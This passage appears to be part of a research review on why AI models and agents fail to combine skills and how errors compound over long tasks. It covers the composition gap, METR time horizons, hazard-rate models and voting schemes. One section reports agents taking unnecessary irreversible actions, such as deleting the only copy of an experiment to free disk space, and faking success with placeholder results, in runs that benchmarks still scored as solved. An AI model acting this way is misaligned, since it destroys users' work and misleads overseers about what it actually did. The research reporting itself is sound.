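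This 47-point difference comes from very few cases. DeepHermes failed 9 of 19, and Qwen3 failed none of 17. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about once in 1,000 times, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The models also come from different developers and differ in more than their training method.

Every model did badly on questions that combined more facts. Qwen3 failed 39% of the eligible four-fact questions asking which events came after a given one, and 93% of those asking for the events in order. The gates test only whether the model knows the dates, so a model that knows four dates but can't sort four numbers would count as failing to combine, although sorting is arguably another step that nobody tested. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures and found that 28% came from scoring or formatting, with the reasoning mostly right.

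### Failing with all the answers in hand

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, went further and gave models the answers to the intermediate steps. In their OracleLadder method, a strong model breaks a math problem into intermediate goals, about two per problem. The model under test first attempts each goal separately. It then attempts the whole problem under three conditions: with no help, with the list of goals, and with the list and the correct answer to each goal. The model gets eight attempts at each goal and at the whole problem under each condition, and one success counts as a solution. A problem falls into the composition gap if the model solves every goal separately but doesn't solve the whole problem under any of the three conditions.

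Across six models and 354 problems, 33–48% of problems fell into the gap. An automated review attributed 22–29% of these to grading errors, such as software failing to read a correct answer in unusual notation. Excluding them leaves 24–37% of problems in the gap.

These percentages describe a set of problems that Wang and colleagues chose because they showed a gap. They started with 2,000 problems and kept those that one small model failed in all eight attempts, although it solved every intermediate goal at least once. They also tried two sets of contest problems selected only for failure on the whole problem. In those sets, 0 of 35 problems and 1 of 38 showed the gap, because the model nearly always failed at least one goal when given it separately. The contest problems had about five goals each and longer answers, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from the first set.

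Counting one success in eight as solving a step is also lenient. Suppose a model solves each of two steps 20% of the time and combines them perfectly. The probability that it solves each step at least once in eight attempts is $(1-0.8^8)^2$, or 69%. But it solves both in the same attempt at the whole problem only 4% of the time, so it fails all eight attempts with probability $0.96^8$, or 72%. A test without help would often record a composition gap for this model, even though it combines the steps perfectly.

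OracleLadder mostly avoids this problem, because a model that receives the answers to the steps doesn't need to solve them. But the model must still get from those answers to the final one, and the test never scores that last step separately, because that would give away the solution. If the model fails because the last step is hard or the list omits a step, the method still records a failure to combine.

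Two of the researchers examined 100 problems that one of the models had never solved. They judged that in 50 the list of steps was missing a necessary one, in 26 the reference answer was faulty, and in 18 the model had failed to combine the steps. If the sample is typical, the model failed to combine the steps in about a tenth of its 354 problems. The model solved 11 of the 18 at least once in a new set of attempts, and a later check found faulty reference answers for 5 of them.

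The label also depends on how finely someone divides the problem. When a second model wrote about seven goals per problem instead of two, gpt-oss-20b failed at least one goal on its own in all 12 problems that had been in its composition gap, so none of them stayed there. Some of this comes from the second model's goals being harder, but the same weakness may look like poor combining when the problem is divided into two large steps and like a missing skill when it is divided into seven small ones.

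In at least one case, a system that could do each step failed to combine them. Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate goals of a geometry problem in all eight attempts, but when it was given both answers, it still got the final area wrong all eight times. Another model solved the problem from the same information in six of eight attempts.

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) provides stronger evidence that unreliability on individual tasks does not fully explain failures on their combinations. It used only tasks that a model had solved in three out of three attempts, and put several of them into one prompt. Accuracy fell on every dataset except two that need little reasoning. Truncation does not explain the drop, since fewer than 1% of answers reached the length limit in most datasets. Some unreliable tasks will still have passed the three-attempt filter, because a model that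 solves a task 80% of the time gets three out of three about half the time.

### What goes wrong between the parts and the whole?

Sometimes a model fails on a combined problem because it has no plan. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 38 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. It solved 2 without help, 17 when given a list of each problem's intermediate goals, and only 5 when given a list from a different problem. Adding the goals' answers to the correct list did not raise the count further (it solved 15). The model mainly lacked the route to the solution, which a test of the separate steps provides because the test's writer has already chosen the steps.

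In other cases the model gets the individual steps right but combines them incorrectly. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (2026) tested models on logic questions in which several options can be correct. A typical question has four statements and six options, and each option applies two logical operations to the statements. On the easier questions, models judged the single statements correctly but left correct options out of their final answer. The paper suggests that training on single-answer benchmarks has taught the models to stop too early.

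A model may also answer a combined question without carrying out the separate steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied two-step questions such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish. They used a technique that converts the contents of a network's intermediate layers into the nearest words. When Llama 3 (3B) answered the opposite-and-translate question correctly, the English opposite typically appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name didn't appear, and the model seemed to go directly from the film to the year.

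Most examples clearly followed one of these two routes, and the route had little to do with whether the model answered correctly. The direct route was more common where a single fixed shift in the model's internal representation of words led from question to answer. This matters for the transport assumption because, if the model finds the year without first finding the director, its score on naming directors measures a step it doesn't take when answering the combined question.

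### Ability left unused

An agent may also put less effort into a step when that step is part of a larger job. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by using a model's results on the parts of a task to predict how well it should do on the whole. In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%.

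The researchers first gave each model a single block and asked only for its height, and recorded how far off its estimates were. They then simulated 10,000 towers. In each simulation they added errors drawn from that record to the true heights and picked the two blocks that looked tallest. The average result, $R^*$, is what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully within the task as it did alone. With $R$ as its actual average and $R_0$ as the average for random choices, they define

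$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{R-R_0}{R^*-R_0}$$

If random towers average 15 cm, the predicted height is 18 cm and the model achieves 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A weak model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. They fell furthest short when they had to gather information, often because they took too few measurements. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error, so skipping measurements makes the tower shorter. Encouraging the models to try hard helped only somewhat. The invoice assistant could fail in the same way by looking up the supplier's record when that is its only task but skipping the lookup when it has ten others.

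Everitt and colleagues' method gives testers a prediction to compare with the model's performance on the whole task. If the model falls short, either it did a subtask less well within the whole task than alone, or the whole task needs an ability that the subtasks didn't test.

### Obeying many simple instructions at once

Combinations can be hard even when no step depends on another. For example, a user may ask for an answer under 200 words, in French, with three headings and no mention of prices. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 such constraints at once, using software to make all 369,753 checks. The strongest model satisfied all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% with three or fewer.

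Much of this follows from multiplying probabilities. A model that satisfies each constraint 90.6% of the time, independently of the others, will satisfy seven at once only half the time. But the models also got worse at individual constraints as the number grew. The loss per added constraint was twice as large for constraints on an answer's structure as for constraints on its words. Performance fell on constraints that a model must keep track of throughout its answer, but hardly fell on those that require a single decision.

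Earlier work found the same decline with much longer lists. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a particular keyword. The strongest models held steady up to a certain number and then declined more sharply, so a test with ten rules can miss a drop that begins at a hundred.

Instructions in real products are harder still, because they mix rules about format, content and tools with conditions such as "if the customer asks for a refund, check the date first". *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that the best model in one test fully satisfied fewer than 30% of these long instructions. It also reports that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brings compliance back to 90–100%. In those cases the model could meet all the requirements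 together, so the failure came from how the prompt presented them.

*ComplexIF* (November 2026) tested 14 models on constraints spread over several turns of a conversation and found the problem "far from solved." The test includes only tasks where a strong model could satisfy every constraint, so contradictory constraints don't explain the failures.

### When does theory guarantee composition?

The simplest guarantee applies when the correct output is a sum of separate contributions. Suppose a courier's price is a charge for the country plus a charge for the weight class:

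$$f(i,j)=a_i+b_j$$

Someone who knows three prices can then work out a fourth, because

$$f(i,j)=f(i,l)+f(k,j)-f(k,l)$$

With 10 countries and 10 weight classes, there are 100 prices, but 19 of them can be enough to determine the rest, for example the prices of every weight class for one country and of one weight class for every country.

To determine the remaining prices, the known combinations must link all the countries and weight classes together, not just include each one somewhere. Suppose the known prices are all for light parcels to the first five countries or heavy parcels to the other five. One could then add $5 to the charge for each of the first five countries and subtract $5 from the charge for each light class without changing any known price. But the price of a heavy parcel to the first country would rise by $5, so the known prices don't determine it. The same requirement is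 one way to understand SCAN, where "jump" appeared only by itself, while "turn left" appeared with many other words.

The learner must also use the right structure. In 2022, Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma proved that models that add up separate functions of separate features can extrapolate to new combinations if the features vary independently enough in training. In 2024, Simon Schug and colleagues proved a similar result for a class of networks whose modules multiply as well as add. Neither result requires every combination to appear in the training data. An ordinary language model has no such structure built in, so these theorems don't cover it.

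Many real rules also treat a combination differently from the sum of its parts. If heavy parcels to islands carry a special fee, you can't work out that fee from the prices of light parcels to islands and heavy parcels to the mainland. The approval rule can have similar exceptions, for example for invoices above $1,000 from a supplier on a pre-approved contract. To find out whether the assistant handles the exception, somebody has to test that combination.

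### Can training close the gap?

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same questions, each involving two or four facts. Knowledge of the single facts was nearly the same across the three versions, between 85% and 89%. The table shows how often each version failed four-fact questions after passing both gates.

| Training | Failures with four facts |
|---|---|
| None | 69.8% |
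| Imitating correct final answers | 63.8% |
| Imitating written reasoning and answers | 76.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.5% |

This is better evidence than the comparison between DeepHermes and Qwen3, because the starting model and the questions were the same. Reinforcement learning cut the failures by about two thirds, while training the model to imitate reasoning made it slightly worse.

The improvement carried over only partly to longer questions. The version trained with reinforcement learning on two- and four-fact questions still failed 74% of the eight-fact questions, compared with 81% before training. A longer training run that also included six-fact questions reduced the failure rate only to 72%. Once the training included eight-fact questions, the rate fell to 36%. So a developer can't assume that training on short combinations will fix failures on long ones.

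Training on combinations seems to teach a model something it doesn't learn from single steps. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) took a model trained on chains of three functions and trained it further with reinforcement learning, either on single functions or on chains of three. Training on single functions raised its score on unseen chains of four by 10 points, to 14.8%, and training on chains of three raised it much more. According to the paper, chains show the model how the output of one function becomes the input of the next.

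Learning the single skills still matters. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that first learned the single skills and then received reinforcement learning on combinations got 36.9% of unseen combinations right, compared with 10.5% for a model that learned by imitating worked combinations. In both papers, the better method used reinforcement learning on combinations. The reward doesn't need to cover the intermediate steps, since *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found improvements on several benchmarks from rewarding only the final output.

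### Does written-out reasoning help?

Writing out the steps lets a model use its intermediate results instead of having to produce the answer at once. When Yu and colleagues turned on Qwen3-8B's long reasoning mode, the model solved 23 of the 32 questions it had failed with the mode off (13 of 18 with four facts, 7 of 10 with six and 3 of 4 with eight). Its failure rate fell to 4% on ordering events, but it still failed 53% of the questions about which events came after a given one.

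Khandelwal and Pavlick compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same generation. Among questions whose steps a model could do, GPT-4o failed 49% of the combinations, while the reasoning model o4-mini failed 18%. DeepSeek's ordinary model failed 41% and its reasoning model 31%. In the Llama 3 family, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest, but it did not improve between the model with 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion.

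Writing out the steps doesn't always help. The models in Alazraki and colleagues' experiment wrote out their reasoning and still lost 29 points. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested whether four audio models could find the right segment of a recording, work out the question in it and answer it. Spelling out these steps improved all four on factual questions, by 2 to 15 points, but made two of them worse at math. One model appeared to gain 42 points in math when software looked for the answer between the required tags. Most of that gain came from using the tags correctly, and the model's accuracy changed little under a more flexible grader.

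Written reasoning also turns one hard answer into a series of steps, and over a long task errors in those steps can build up.

### The strongest models of late 2026

The detailed measurements of the composition gap come from older or smaller models. The largest model in OracleLadder was DeepSeek-V3.1, from 2025, and the models that went through both gates in *Composition Collapse* had 7 to 8 billion parameters. The gains from reasoning and reinforcement learning are good reason to expect smaller gaps in the newest models on short questions like these, but the studies don't measure how much smaller.

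When a system fails a whole task, the result doesn't show whether it was unable to do some step or could do every step but failed to combine them. In the business tasks of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 failed 106 of 507 tasks in all 20 attempts. To find out why, a tester would have to check the answer keys for errors and then run Opus 5 on the separate steps of those 106 tasks.

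## How do errors build up over a long task?

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the task, it will fail most tasks of 100 steps. This largely explains why long tasks are hard, and it also explains why a small improvement on single steps can let an agent finish much longer tasks. Real agents can do worse than this calculation predicts, because one error can lead to others, or better, because they sometimes repair their errors.

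### If every step carries the same risk

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ whatever happened before, and any failure is final. The task then succeeds with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

$$n_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

An agent that is 99% accurate on each step reaches this point at 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate reaches it at 693. Anyone who needs the whole task to succeed 99% of the time has to settle for much shorter tasks:

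| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue from this formula that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. If each model in a series could do tasks twice as long as the previous model could, going from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, their single-step accuracies would be 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Someone who looked only at these scores would see the gains shrink from 21 points to 4 and might conclude that progress was slowing.

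However, the formula implies that a test of separate steps can miss a large difference between models. Models with step accuracies of 99.9% and 99.99% differ tenfold in the length of task they can do. On a test of 1,000 separate steps, the first makes one error on average and the second usually makes none, but the first also gets a perfect score more than a third of the time.

### Keeping a running total

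To test whether the formula describes how models behave, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

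All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error less than half the time. A model with constant 99% accuracy would not have fallen below half until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although their first-turn scores had almost no room to improve. The models were also nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they struggled to keep a running total while looking numbers up.

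Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to a total that was already wrong. The growing length of the text or the model's own earlier errors might have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with all correct ones or with a mix containing a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

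Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as more errors were inserted into the history, an effect called self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost unaffected by length but still did worse after errors. Self-conditioning may occur because models learn from text to continue in the manner of what came before, which here included wrong answers.

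Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For the ordinary models, deleting old turns from the conversation helped, but that only works when the task does not depend on those turns. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models until the extra text filled their context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes while rechecking.

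Because the researchers changed only the history, the experiment shows that errors can cause further errors, at least in models that answer directly. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so this mechanism probably matters less for them. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, though they admit that deciding which steps are wrong in such tasks is subjective.

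Reasoning also let models do far more work in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up the numbers for 2,176 words, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do so for 432. If every addition were equally reliable, this would mean about one error in 10,000 additions for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude Sonnet 4. Telling the two models apart by testing single additions would take many thousands of items.

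### Task length in human working time

Debugging a program has no set number of steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays specialists to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task, usually six times, and fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

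A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish these several times faster. It doesn't measure how many such tasks an agent can do in a row. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 workers could each do one. The company therefore can't tell from a horizon of many hours how many invoices its assistant will process before making a mistake.

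Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and GPT-5, from that summer, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

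In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and shows that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, when asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. So a horizon measured on software tasks with automatic scoring is weak evidence about how models perform on equally long work of other kinds.

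The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain, and the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's estimates of human time were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another.

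### Does the risk stay constant?

METR's data also show how success declines as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests a simple model in which an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It is the $p^n$ model with minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks, since it would have to get through both days.

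Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. A constant hazard also makes the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted S-curve, and the curve's steepness fixes the ratio between them.

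Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra number $k$ for the shape of the decline. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is

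$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

The hazard is constant when $k=1$ and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, writing that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He puts $k$ at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. The figure for people predicts a 22% success rate at 12 hours, which fits the earlier anomaly well.

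Jacob Hilton had already proposed another explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task contains more subtasks, so it is also more likely to contain a very hard one. Hilton's model assumes that the hardest subtask alone decides the outcome. Suppose every subtask has a random difficulty, and the agent's ability is the highest of several random draws from the same distribution. If the task gets $n_T$ draws and the agent $n_M$, each draw is equally likely to be the highest of all, so

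$$P(\text{success})=\frac{n_M}{n_M+n_T}$$

If $n_T$ is proportional to the task's length, an agent succeeds one third of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon. The formula also predicts that METR's S-curves have a steepness of 1 on a suitable scale. The fitted values for AI models range from 0.71 to 1.13. Most are slightly below 1, which is what noisy measurements of task length would produce. Hilton concedes that agents also fail on subtasks other than the hardest, and Ord's original model leaves out recovery from small errors.

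The three curves give these success rates:

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, $k=0.6$ | Hardest subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |

At twice the horizon, the Weibull curve and Hilton's differ by two percentage points, and METR's data are far too noisy to show which is right. The curves differ much more for short tasks that the agent must almost never fail. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, the longest task it completes 99% of the time would take a person about 9 minutes under a constant hazard, 6 minutes under Hilton's model and half a minute under the Weibull curve. Ord reports a twentyfold difference between the Weibull and METR's S-curve when both are fitted to the data. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain",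 but a company would need them to judge whether an agent could make payments unsupervised.

In a talk in December 2025, Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, started from a weaker assumption. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance of doing step $i$ well enough, given that the earlier steps went well enough. Multiplying these chances gives the exact success rate, as explained earlier, and one can also write the product as

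$$P(\text{success})=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{1}{\pi_i}\Big)$$

If the sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, $n$, the hazard is constant, and if it grows as a power of $n$, the result is a Weibull curve. Ududec fitted a Weibull model that allowed for differences between tasks. Unlike METR's curve, it accounted for certain groups of AI models doing unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. It did not account for a similar pattern among groups of tasks.

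### A falling hazard need not mean that agents become safer

METR's data record whether agents succeed at short and long tasks, not when they fail, so Hamilton's result doesn't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the first hours of a task. Ord had noted in a footnote to the first paper that mixing easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose an agent gets through each hour with probability 90% on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to fall overall because the agent has usually failed the hard tasks already.

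Results from METR are good evidence of such a mixture. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, an agent would pass all six attempts on only one task in 64. The same clustering of failures makes pass^k much higher than the product of the single-attempt success rates.

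The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap*, still consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks.

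### Why one mistake can be so expensive

These curves show how success declines, but not how an error affects later steps. Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert's decisions, worked this out in 2010. Suppose a learner copies a driver and disagrees with the driver's choice in a share $e$ of the situations the driver meets. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the learner never practices recovering from the edge of the road. If it drifts there, it may do the wrong thing at every remaining moment.

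Let the trip have $T$ steps, with each bad step costing up to 1. The learner goes wrong for the first time at step $t$ with probability at most about $e$, and it can then lose all $T-t+1$ remaining steps. The expected loss is therefore at most about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1)=e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of $T$. With $e$ at 0.1% and 100 steps, the learner can lose about 5 steps on average, while an error rate of 0.1% that held everywhere would cost only 0.1. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this kind, $eT^2$, and showed that the quadratic growth can really occur.

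Their remedy, published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, is called DAgger. The learner drives, the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on those answers and drives again. If $e$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, the number of errors is about $eT$. The total damage is also of that order as long as the expert could recover quickly from any single error. If one wrong turn can send the car off a cliff, the damage can be much greater, even though $e$ is measured in the right situations.

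The result shows how much a false transport assumption can matter. If a company tests its assistant's steps on records left by a careful clerk, it measures $e$ in the situations the clerk faced. The loss in use can then grow with the square of the task's length instead of in proportion to it.

Later work showed that the squared bound is often too pessimistic. The square arises because both the chance of going wrong and the amount left to lose grow with the number of steps. If a task is worth 1 for success and 0 for failure, the loss cannot exceed the chance of ever departing from the expert, which is at most $eT$ by the union bound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, 2024) studies copying with the standard training objective of language models and assumes that the learner can represent the expert's behavior exactly. It shows that if the total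 payoff is bounded and the learner applies one rule at every step, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. This guarantee concerns whole demonstrations, so it does not help a tester who has only an error rate for single steps.

### Where 2,518 agent runs went wrong

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how errors spread in realistic work, using 2,518 runs by agents on standard benchmarks. In most runs the agent worked at a computer's command line, in 565 it repaired software, and in 102 it analyzed biological data. The command-line and software runs averaged about 30 steps and went up to 200. People marked the first mistake in each run, meaning a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. For the command-line and software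 runs, the researchers also had labels for all the remaining steps.

In software repair, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In command-line work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was about 13.5 times as likely to be wrong after an error in software repair, and about 11 times as likely in command-line work.

An average error rate can be badly misleading. If these rates held at every step of a 28-step software run, about 5% of steps would be wrong overall, and about 43% of runs would contain no errors. If errors were equally common but independent, only 25% of runs would be error-free. Clustered errors therefore leave more runs error-free, but the runs they do affect contain several errors.

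The ratios don't show how much of this the first error caused. They pool runs by different models on different tasks, and a weak model or a confusing task will produce many errors in one run even if none leads to another. The running-total experiment did establish a cause, but only in a very artificial task. Rahman and colleagues offer some further evidence. They used language models to sort 6,967 mistakes into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones, and the share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Invalid commands and other faulty actions were the most common mistakes, but faulty reasoning and planning more often came first.

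Of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, 30.5% still solved the task. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged in its written reasoning that anything had gone wrong. Agents rarely caught an error without an error message. About 84% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct, so someone who checked only the last step would usually have missed the failure. About 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

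How often agents recovered from a mistake depended heavily on the kind of work. In software repair, they solved the task 72% of the time after a mistake, although in 76% of cases they reasoned without noticing it. In command-line work, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test shows a programmer what is broken and a passing one confirms the repair. They treat the comparison as tentative because the samples were smaller and the tasks differ in other ways.

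### Damage in runs that count as successes

An agent can also recover and finish the task after doing something irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then built the project, and the benchmark recorded a success.

Rahman and colleagues had language models review all the runs for unsafe actions, and the models flagged 65. None of these actions was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not mention any risk. Many came late in long runs, when an agent was short of space or other resources. Between 3 and 14 of the runs that the benchmarks scored as solved included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them.

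That is at most about one run in 180, and the count is uncertain because the two judges disagreed. But if a company runs an agent thousands of times a week, even the lower figure would mean several such losses a week. The reviewers also found agents that faked success, for example by writing placeholder results. This happened most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check. Neither problem shows up in a success rate, so testers need to check what an agent changed along the way as well as whether it finished.

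### Catching errors before they spread

If an agent repairs some of its errors, the simple formula needs a small change. Let $r$ be the share of errors that the agent or a checker catches and fixes in time, which for an irreversible action means before the action is taken. Each step then ruins the task with probability $(1-p)(1-r)$. At 99% accuracy per step, catching nine errors in ten lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as cutting the error rate per step to a tenth.

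Finding the first mistake in a failed run is difficult. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to do this, the best model for each kind of work identified the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of command-line runs. Allowing an error of three steps either way raised this only to about half. Judging whether a run had failed was easier, but some models raised many false alarms and others missed most failures. On software runs, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32% of the failures. GPT-5.5 caught 82%, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed.

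The researchers then trained a small model called Scout on the human labels. Scout scores several complete attempts at the same task and picks the one most likely to be right. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the attempt. On the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose less, from 75.6% to 78.0%. Like any form of retrying, the method works only where the agent can start again from a clean state.

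A system can complete much longer tasks if each step can be checked separately. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system built from language models had solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each model call chose one move, given only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer led every other by a set number of votes.

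Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes agree on the same answer. If the winner must lead by $k$ votes, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\big(\frac{1-p}{p}\big)^k}$$

With $p$ at 99.8%, a single vote per move would give practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 1.5%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per move.

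Few office tasks meet the conditions that make this possible. Someone must already have divided the task into small steps and supplied the rule for each. The votes must be easy to compare, as they are for a move in a puzzle but not for a paragraph of a report. Nothing may take effect until the vote is over. The right answer must also be the model's most likely answer at every step, since voting only makes the most likely answer more certain to win. If one step in 1,000 were of a kind the model usually got wrong, the million-step puzzle would contain about 1,000 of them. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which they took as signs of confused reasoning.

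Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' experiment than in the puzzle. A Gemma3 model that took a majority vote on each new running total lasted only slightly longer than it did without voting, and it did not do as well as when it wrote out its reasoning. The puzzle's separate model calls had an advantage because they never saw earlier errors. The invoice assistant could use votes to read an account number, because it can compare several readings before any money moves. But if the scan is so blurred that a 3 looks like an 8, every reading may give the same wrong account number.

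## Do separate judgments agree with judgments of their combinations?

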